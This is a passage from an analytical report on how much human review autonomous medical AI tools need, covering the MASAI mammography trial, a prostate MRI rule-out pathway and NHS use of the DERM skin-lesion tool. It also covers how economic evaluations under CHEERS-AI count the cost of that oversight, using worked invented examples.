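In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which women need two readers. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

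*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
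|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. If nearly all of that reduction came from dropping second readings, close to nine in ten women screened with AI had only one radiologist read their scans.

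The researchers decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target but doesn't prove that interval cancers fell. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, but the trial can't separate the effect of the software's marks from the effect of its triage.

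MASAI provides the best evidence of any case here, and it supports reducing human reading but not eliminating it. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software alone chose which ones would not get a second reader. The study of software versions shows why it would be risky to use MASAI to justify leaving some mammograms unread. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A programme that left all mammograms with lower scores unread would therefore have missed the other 12.9%, or about one in eight of the cancers it now finds. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the same cancers.

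Other programmes have replaced one of the two readers with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which this halved the number of independent human readings and kept cancer detection steady. However, arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements, rose by 38%, which offset some of the saved work.

Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, whose researchers ran the MASAI trial. The lead researcher calls the bar for starting "rather low", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. That is true of installation, but a region that buys a different product, or changes the score that brings in a second reader, is no longer using the system the trial tested.

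### A prostate MRI pathway, step by step

Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, work out how a hospital could run software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans. Theirs is a legal analysis of an example system and contains no performance data of its own. The pathway runs as follows:

1. The hospital sends the scan and relevant clinical details to the software.
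2. The software sorts each case into one of three groups: confident negative, uncertain negative, or likely significant cancer.
3. For a confident negative, the software's output is the final diagnosis. A radiologist reads all the others.
4. Staff can override the software and send any case to a radiologist, for example if the image is poor or a new test result raises suspicion. They record the reason.
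5. The system logs each output with its confidence score, the software version, the scanner settings and any override.
6. Radiologists re-read a fixed random share of the confident negatives, and urologists and pathologists report cancers that the software ruled out.
7. If several missed cancers come to light, the hospital reports them as a suspected serious incident. It may have to switch off the rule-out for the affected scanners until the manufacturer has fixed the fault.

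The override in step 4 is weaker than it sounds because a radiologist can't override a confident negative result she never opens. The MRI operator sees the scan and can flag a blurred image, but does not diagnose cancer. The most useful person may be the urologist, who knows that the patient's blood test has worsened and can ask why the scan was clear. The hospital should make sure the report shows the urologist that no radiologist read the scan.

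Re-reading a random sample of scans can also miss the software's errors. Shojaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI triage of this kind cut radiologists' work by 12.5%. Suppose, then, that the software rules out 125 of 1,000 scans and misses cancer in five of those 125. If radiologists re-read 13 of the ruled-out scans, there is about a 57% chance that they will see none of the five missed cancers. A clean audit at one hospital would therefore be very weak evidence that the software is safe, and the hospital would have to pool results with others or wait years to collect enough cases.

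Shojaei and colleagues argue that requiring an expert to review every case would undermine the tool's value. They think routine review may be unnecessary once the software's sensitivity and negative predictive value are comparable to those of expert radiologists. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, and it rises when fewer patients have the disease. A value measured at a hospital that scans many low-risk men would therefore overstate how reliable the software's negative results are in a clinic whose patients are mostly high-risk, so sensitivity is the safer guide.

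### The argument for removing the reviewer

The argument for letting tools act without a clinician reviewing each case is that they perform about as well as the clinicians who would check them, there aren't enough clinicians, and the checks add little.

MASAI and the DERM studies give the first part some support, with the reservations above. But for skin lesions in general, the meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* concluded that current performance does not support autonomous diagnosis, because accuracy on carefully selected images often does not carry over to smartphone photographs and primary care. It pooled many tools, so it is a reason to demand evidence on the particular product, not a judgement of DERM itself.

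The English NHS has too few dermatologists. According to a 2021 report that NICE cites, it had 659 consultant dermatologists, 159 full-time vacancies and at least ten hospital trusts with no consultant dermatologist. People with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait longer because urgent referrals, most of which turn out to be for harmless conditions, take up the appointments. Delay also harms patients, and a comparison that counts only the cancers the software misses leaves out that harm.

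DERM is less certain to relieve the shortage. The software recognises only certain kinds of lesion and doesn't diagnose the other skin conditions that patients on the urgent pathway sometimes have. Clinical experts told the committee that many of these patients might move to the non-urgent queue, where a dermatologist would still have to see them.

The third part fails for DERM on NICE's own figures. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone found 95% of cancers, a second read could raise this to around 98%. If 600 of 10,000 patients had cancer, DERM alone would miss 30, and the second read would find 18 of those. If DERM cleared 3,000 patients, the second reader would find six cancers per 1,000 cases, about the same rate as MASAI's radiologists found per 1,000 women screened. Health services plainly think a yield of that size can be worth a specialist's time, although many skin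 cancers are less dangerous than breast cancer.

If the second reader overturned 40% of the discharges, as in the study by Thomas and colleagues, 1,200 patients would go back into the urgent pathway, or 67 for each cancer found. The second reader would therefore catch cancers but also undo much of the saving. Whether to keep the second reader depends on what dermatologists would otherwise do with the time, which is why NICE's request for separate workload data matters.

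### Four objections

A study with a few hundred cancers may include very few of the rare types. NICE's briefing *Safety considerations* warns that skin AI tools have not been tested on every type of skin cancer and could miss the rare ones. A second reader would help only if she could recognise them from a photograph. A dermatologist in the clinic could also examine the rest of the patient's skin and find a lesion that nobody had photographed, but experts told NICE that services were too stretched to do this at present.

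The patients studied were unrepresentative. None of those in the face-to-face study had black skin, and only 1% in the teledermatology study did. The company's later data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small, so NICE required a health professional to review anyone in this group whom DERM would discharge. Skin Analytics told the committee that health professionals are themselves less accurate with these patients. Their review can still catch cancers that DERM missed, and it can't cause any to be missed because it can only call more patients in. The company estimates that the rule affects 2% to 4% of patients, so it adds little work for the service.

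About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible for DERM, including those on the palms, soles and nails. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which carry a higher risk of cancer. Dermatologists see the excluded lesions directly, which is safe as long as the staff taking the photographs apply the exclusions correctly.

Brown and Yamoah argue that accountability usually follows the decision-maker and becomes unclear when no clinician reviews the output. For example, the standard notice in NICE's guidance on DERM leaves professionals responsible for decisions "appropriate to the circumstances of the individual patient", but when DERM discharges someone, no professional has made such a decision. Responsibility could lie with the manufacturer or with the hospital that chose autonomous use. They should agree in their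 contract how to divide it before DERM discharges its first patient.

Lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried that patients might distrust a result from AI alone and go back to their GP. Interviews with 21 people who had been offered DERM found high satisfaction, particularly with its speed, though some valued the reassurance of a professional's review. If many patients did return to their GPs, the service would save less, and the GPs' best way to settle the question would be to refer them again.

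### Human review on request

Brown and Yamoah propose that every autonomous system should let a patient or clinician have a professional review its output before anyone acts on it. Buyers would check for this before signing a contract. Staff or the app would also tell patients, in plain language, that a computer had analysed their data and that they could ask for a person.

The proposal answers the fourth objection directly and could take little of dermatologists' time. If 50 of 3,000 patients whom DERM discharged asked for a second read, a dermatologist would review 50 cases instead of 3,000. NHS England's consent process already lets patients refuse AI at the start, but many people will only want a person to review their case once they have seen the result.

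Letting patients ask for human review is a poor safeguard against missed disease, because people who receive good news rarely question it. The right to human review under data protection law is limited for the same reason. The patients who asked would tend to be the anxious and the well-informed, who aren't necessarily those with cancer. The right works better for someone told that she may have tuberculosis, who has a reason to want a check before further tests.

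Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that the proposal is also untested, and they list its feasibility in poorly staffed facilities as a question for research. A clinic that uses software because the nearest radiologist is a day's travel away can't offer quick review. It could send the image to a radiologist elsewhere, but a patient with suspected tuberculosis should not have to wait for that review to be tested. A workable version would include a deadline for the review and a plan for the patient until then.

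### Conditions for autonomous use

Of the conditions in the table, only NICE's come from an HTA decision. The others come from a trial protocol and a proposal. The thresholds for DERM are based on the company's own targets, which appear in a *Response* to critics of the study by Thomas and colleagues.

| Condition | DERM in the NHS | MASAI | Prostate MRI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted population | Adults with eligible lesions; second read for black or brown skin | Women in routine screening | Poor or incomplete scans go to a radiologist |
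| Threshold | Sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, 90% for basal cell carcinoma | A score of 10 brings a second reader | Only confident negatives skip the radiologist |
| Audit sample | NICE sets no size | Not needed; a radiologist reads every mammogram | A fixed random share of ruled-out scans |
| Monitoring | Regular performance checks | Two years' follow-up for interval cancers | Logs, overrides and reports of missed cancers |
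| Time limit | Three years, with annual checks by NICE | None | None, but the hospital can suspend the rule-out |

A time limit is useful only if someone is prepared to act when it expires. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the company falls behind on evidence, and after three years it will decide on routine use. By then, hospitals may have reorganised their clinics around DERM and reassigned their second readers, which would make withdrawal hard. However, NICE advises the NHS to consider the review when agreeing the length of contracts.

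The guidance doesn't set an error rate at which a hospital must bring back the second read. The company's sensitivity targets could serve as the threshold, but a hospital can't calculate sensitivity without knowing which discharged patients had cancer. NICE's evidence plan lists the national cancer registry as a possible source of data. If the NHS matched every patient DERM discharged against the registry, it would find cancers diagnosed later at any hospital in England. Those results would take months or years to arrive, so a hospital that discharges patients without review would still need to re-read a random sample of their photographs each week, while there is time to call patients back.

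## What oversight costs and how assessments count it

Re-reading a sample of DERM's discharges each week takes dermatologists' time, which the hospital has to pay for. An HTA body that leaves out such costs will overstate how much money the software saves.

### From the claimed saving to the net saving

In an invented example, a radiologist takes five minutes to read a scan without software and three minutes to check the software's reading. The manufacturer claims its software saves the full five minutes, or 833 hours over 10,000 scans. The table deducts the work that oversight adds in the first year.

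| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 scans without software | 833 |
| Checking the software's outputs | −500 |
| Training 20 radiologists for eight hours each | −160 |
| Auditing a sample and testing updates | −100 |
| Investigating incidents | −40 |
| Net saving | 33 |

The hospital keeps 4% of the claimed saving. It will need less training in later years, but the audits will continue for as long as it uses the software. The 33 hours also come to only 100 minutes per radiologist, too little for the hospital to employ fewer people. Hill and colleagues point out that staff may spend saved time on other tasks, so saving time doesn't necessarily reduce spending.

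Published figures on the cost of auditing are harder to find. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that Stanford's health system spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, a hospital with 40 tools would need 2,300 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. But skipping these checks can leave a decline in performance unnoticed. At the University of Pennsylvania, a routine check found that an algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting which cancer patients would die. The oncologist who led the study said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' treatment and end-of-life preferences.

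Oversight can also create work elsewhere in the service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one of two readers with AI cuts human initial readings by 46.4% but raises the number of cases that need arbitration from 7,740 to 12,408. The study's totals imply that one arbitration takes as much time as five initial readings, so the extra arbitrations use up a fifth of the time saved. Total reading time falls by 32.1%. The financial saving could be even smaller where radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration.

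Arbitration also affects which cancers a programme finds. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled the AI for some women whose cancer was found later. An economic evaluation should include both effects.

### What authors report under CHEERS-AI

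The Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) list what authors should disclose when they publish an economic evaluation. The list had 24 items in 2013 and 28 after a 2022 update (Sagoo and Richardson, 2024, *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions*). CHEERS-AI extends this list to AI. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues explain in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* that published evaluations often failed to describe how the AI worked or how it changed care.

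They drew up possible items from two systematic reviews and the 41 studies in them, then put 26 items to a three-round Delphi survey in 2023. Of the 58 people who answered the first round, 31 were health economists; 31 people in all answered the third. Nine participants discussed the results at a meeting, and a group of 13 patient advocates commented on the wording. A steering group of 17 experts made the final decisions and kept, in reworded form, one item that the nine had recommended dropping. The result keeps the 28 CHEERS items, adds AI-specific detail to eight of them, and includes ten new ones. These are the items most relevant to oversight:

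| Item | Wording | What an assessor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 7e | "the purpose of the intervention, including its potential impact on care" | The AI's role in the pathway |
| 7f | "the intended user(s), and how users interact with it" | Who receives the output and what they do with it |
| 7g | "additional requirements to use it" | Staff training, for example |
| AI 1 | "is directive, or whether the user(s) retains autonomy to make the care decision" | Who makes the decision |
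| 14 | "any additional implementation and maintenance costs" | Perhaps the cost of audit |
| AI 10 | "any requirements needed to integrate the AI intervention" | What the service must have in place |

Item AI 1 comes closest to covering human review. Its title, "User autonomy", refers to the clinician's freedom to decide, so high user autonomy normally means that the system has little autonomy. But the guidance lets authors answer with an IMDRF category, such as "drives clinical management", which does not show whether anyone checks the output.

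No item requires the number of minutes per review or the share of outputs that clinicians review. Authors have to report every input to their model, so these figures will appear if the model includes them. Authors who assumed that review was free can truthfully write that the radiologist "retains autonomy" and never mention her time. An HTA body could fix this by also asking for the share of outputs reviewed, the minutes per review and the reviewer's hourly cost. Researchers can measure the minutes easily enough. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a member of the study team used a stopwatch to time the extra review of cases that the AI flagged for recall.

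Authors often don't adequately report the existing checklist items. Elvidge and colleagues tried CHEERS-AI on nine published evaluations and found five items that none reported adequately. *Health economic evaluations of digital health technologies* gives five AI evaluations an average score of 63% for reporting quality, compared with 72% for all the studies it reviewed.

### The cost of each cancer that review recovers

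Suppose the radiologists in the invented hospital cost £120 an hour. A three-minute review then costs £6 per scan, or £60,000 for all 10,000 scans. If the software marks 3,000 scans as uncertain and the radiologists review only those, the cost falls to £18,000.

The hospital saves £42,000. But if it misses two cancers that the radiologists would have caught, full review would have cost £21,000 per additional cancer found, not counting treatment costs and health effects.

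Treatment costs could move this figure in either direction. Finding a cancer early may avoid expensive treatment later. But if the radiologists would also have wrongly called back 70 of the 7,000 patients with confident results, at £150 each, that would add £10,500 and bring the cost of each recovered cancer to £26,250.

Economists usually measure health effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. At the original £21,000 per cancer, review costs £21,000 per QALY if earlier detection gives each patient one extra QALY, and £105,000 per QALY if it gives each patient a fifth of a QALY. The same review could therefore be good value for an aggressive cancer and poor value for a slow-growing one.

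The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the price of a review. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a trial of AI for skin lesions, assumed that a teledermatology review cost £115.44 and took ten minutes of a specialist's time. At £120 an hour, ten minutes costs £20. The higher figure presumably includes photography and administration, which a second reader of DERM's results would not need to repeat. If, as before, DERM clears 3,000 patients and the second reader finds 18 cancers among them, the second read costs about £19,200 per cancer at the higher price and £3,300 at the lower one. If the reader also sends 1,200 patients to face-to-face appointments, at the trial's assumed price of £163.41, that adds about £10,900 per cancer, which would be most of the cost of the second read at the lower price.

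### Human reading in a Swedish model

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, simulated breast screening of 1,000 women every two years from age 40 to 74. They compared standard double reading with AI-supported reading, where a second radiologist reads only the about 30% of scans that the software scores 8 or higher out of 10.

With AI, radiologists did 11,810 fewer readings, which saved €20,703 after discounting future costs. The software licence cost €20,840, slightly more than this saving. AI was still cheaper overall because the model assumed earlier detection, which reduced cancer costs by €59,872 and added 10.8 QALYs.

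Lyth and colleagues then reduced the amount of human reading. The table compares each arrangement with double reading.

| Arrangement | Change in screening costs | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|
| One reader for scores up to 7, two for 8 to 10 | +€552 | 10.8 |
| One reader for every scan | −€8,439 | 8.8 |
| No reader for scores up to 7, one for 8 to 10 | −€29,376 | 5.2 |

Moving from the first arrangement to the last removes one reader from every scan. This saves about €29,900 in screening costs but loses 5.6 QALYs, so the extra reading costs roughly €5,300 per QALY before cancer treatment costs. That is far below the €50,000 per QALY that Lyth and colleagues use to judge value. On these figures, a hospital should keep the readers, even though the arrangement with the fewest readers still does better than standard double reading.

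The modelled health gains are probably too high, however. In the model, AI roughly halves the rate of interval cancers, but the final results of the MASAI trial, published later, showed a rate only 12% lower and did not rule out a small increase. If the first arrangement gains fewer than 5.6 QALYs and removing a reader still loses 5.6, women would be worse off under the last arrangement than under double reading. The loss from removing a reader is also uncertain, because Lyth and colleagues based their assumed 9% fall in detection on a study of single reading, which didn't test what happens when nobody reads the low-risk scans.

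Another of their scenarios shows how easily an evaluation can misprice human reading. They raised the cost of a reading from €2.70 to €4.80, as if an outside company did the work, and found that AI increased screening costs by €31,752. This is surprising, since software that replaces readings should save more when each reading costs more. The result makes sense only if the higher price applies to AI-supported reading but not to double reading. If readings cost €4.80 in both cases, AI would reduce screening costs by about €15,000. The model also has no separate cost for auditing the software.

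### When the trial had more review than the clinic

A cost-effectiveness result can be badly wrong if the analyst takes health outcomes from a trial with full review but costs from a clinic without full review. In the invented hospital, suppose the software costs £2 a scan, and reading a scan without the software takes five minutes and costs £10.

| | No software | Trial: all scans reviewed | Clinic: 3,000 reviewed | Faulty analysis |
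|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Radiologists' time | £100,000 | £60,000 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Total cost | £100,000 | £80,000 | £38,000 | £38,000 |
| Cancers found | 95 | 96 | 94 | 96 |

According to the faulty analysis, the software saves £62,000 and finds one more cancer than radiologists working without it, which would leave a committee little to discuss. In reality, the clinic saves £62,000 but finds one fewer cancer, so the committee should be deciding whether the saving justifies the missed cancer.

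The mismatch can also develop after the assessment. A hospital may start with full review and drop it a year later, or keep it as official policy while radiologists spend only 20 seconds on each scan. In the second case, the hospital might still budget for three minutes per scan, so the change wouldn't appear in its accounts.

DERM could easily run into this problem because NHS England lets hospitals move from a second read to autonomous use. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025) accompanies a spreadsheet that hospitals can use to compare the costs of both arrangements with those of teledermatology and face-to-face appointments. The main results NICE lists are costs and clinic hours, not missed cancers, so a hospital that relied on them would not know how many cancers the second reader catches.

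The evidence on savings is also thin. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, found no published cost-effectiveness study of DERM and criticised how the manufacturer's unpublished model used evidence on accuracy. In its report, NICE lists freeing up dermatologists among DERM's benefits but says it is unclear whether DERM does so. The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, says in its *NICE Resource Impact Tool* that autonomous use brings "significant cost and capacity savings", but the tool's spreadsheet relies on assumptions that NICE tells hospitals to check against their own practice.

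### What sensitivity analysis should vary

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the model's assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. For oversight, the important assumptions are the share of outputs reviewed, the minutes per review, the share of errors the reviewer catches, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, and the reviewer's hourly cost. Any change to the hourly cost should also be made in the comparator.

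People may review only some of the AI's outputs. At the hospital that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, dermatologists remotely reviewed 42% of the lesions that DERM assessed, and the other patients went straight to an appointment. An economic model should also reflect which outputs people review. In the "semi-automated" eye screening that *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* defines, graders check only positive results. The model should therefore include the benefit of removing false alarms but not of finding missed disease.

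Some assumptions have to change together. Cutting review from three minutes to one would save the invented hospital £40,000, but the radiologists would probably catch fewer errors. If the analyst changes only the review time, the shortest review will always look best.

It also helps to calculate the detection rate at which review becomes worthwhile. Suppose the 7,000 confident scans include four missed cancers, and the health service would pay £30,000 to find each one. Reviewing those scans costs £42,000, so it is worthwhile only if the radiologists catch more than 35% of the four on average. The NHS breast-screening readers in the small experiment described earlier found 39% of the cancers their AI had missed, which would only just justify the cost. They found 71% without AI, and the case for review would be strong at that rate.

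Lyth and colleagues report that AI was both cheaper and better in 95.2% of their simulations, but they kept the share of scans with two readers fixed at 30%. The 95.2% therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a hospital does less reading than planned.

Hill and colleagues would make adequate oversight a condition of use rather than model what happens without it. That is sensible for a recommendation, but the committee also needs to know how much depends on the condition, so the analyst should run at least one scenario in which the hospital does not meet it. For DERM, real data could eventually replace some of the assumptions, because NHS England wants hospitals to record how much dermatologist time they use before and after introducing the software. A hospital that drops the second read partway through should report the periods with and without it separately.
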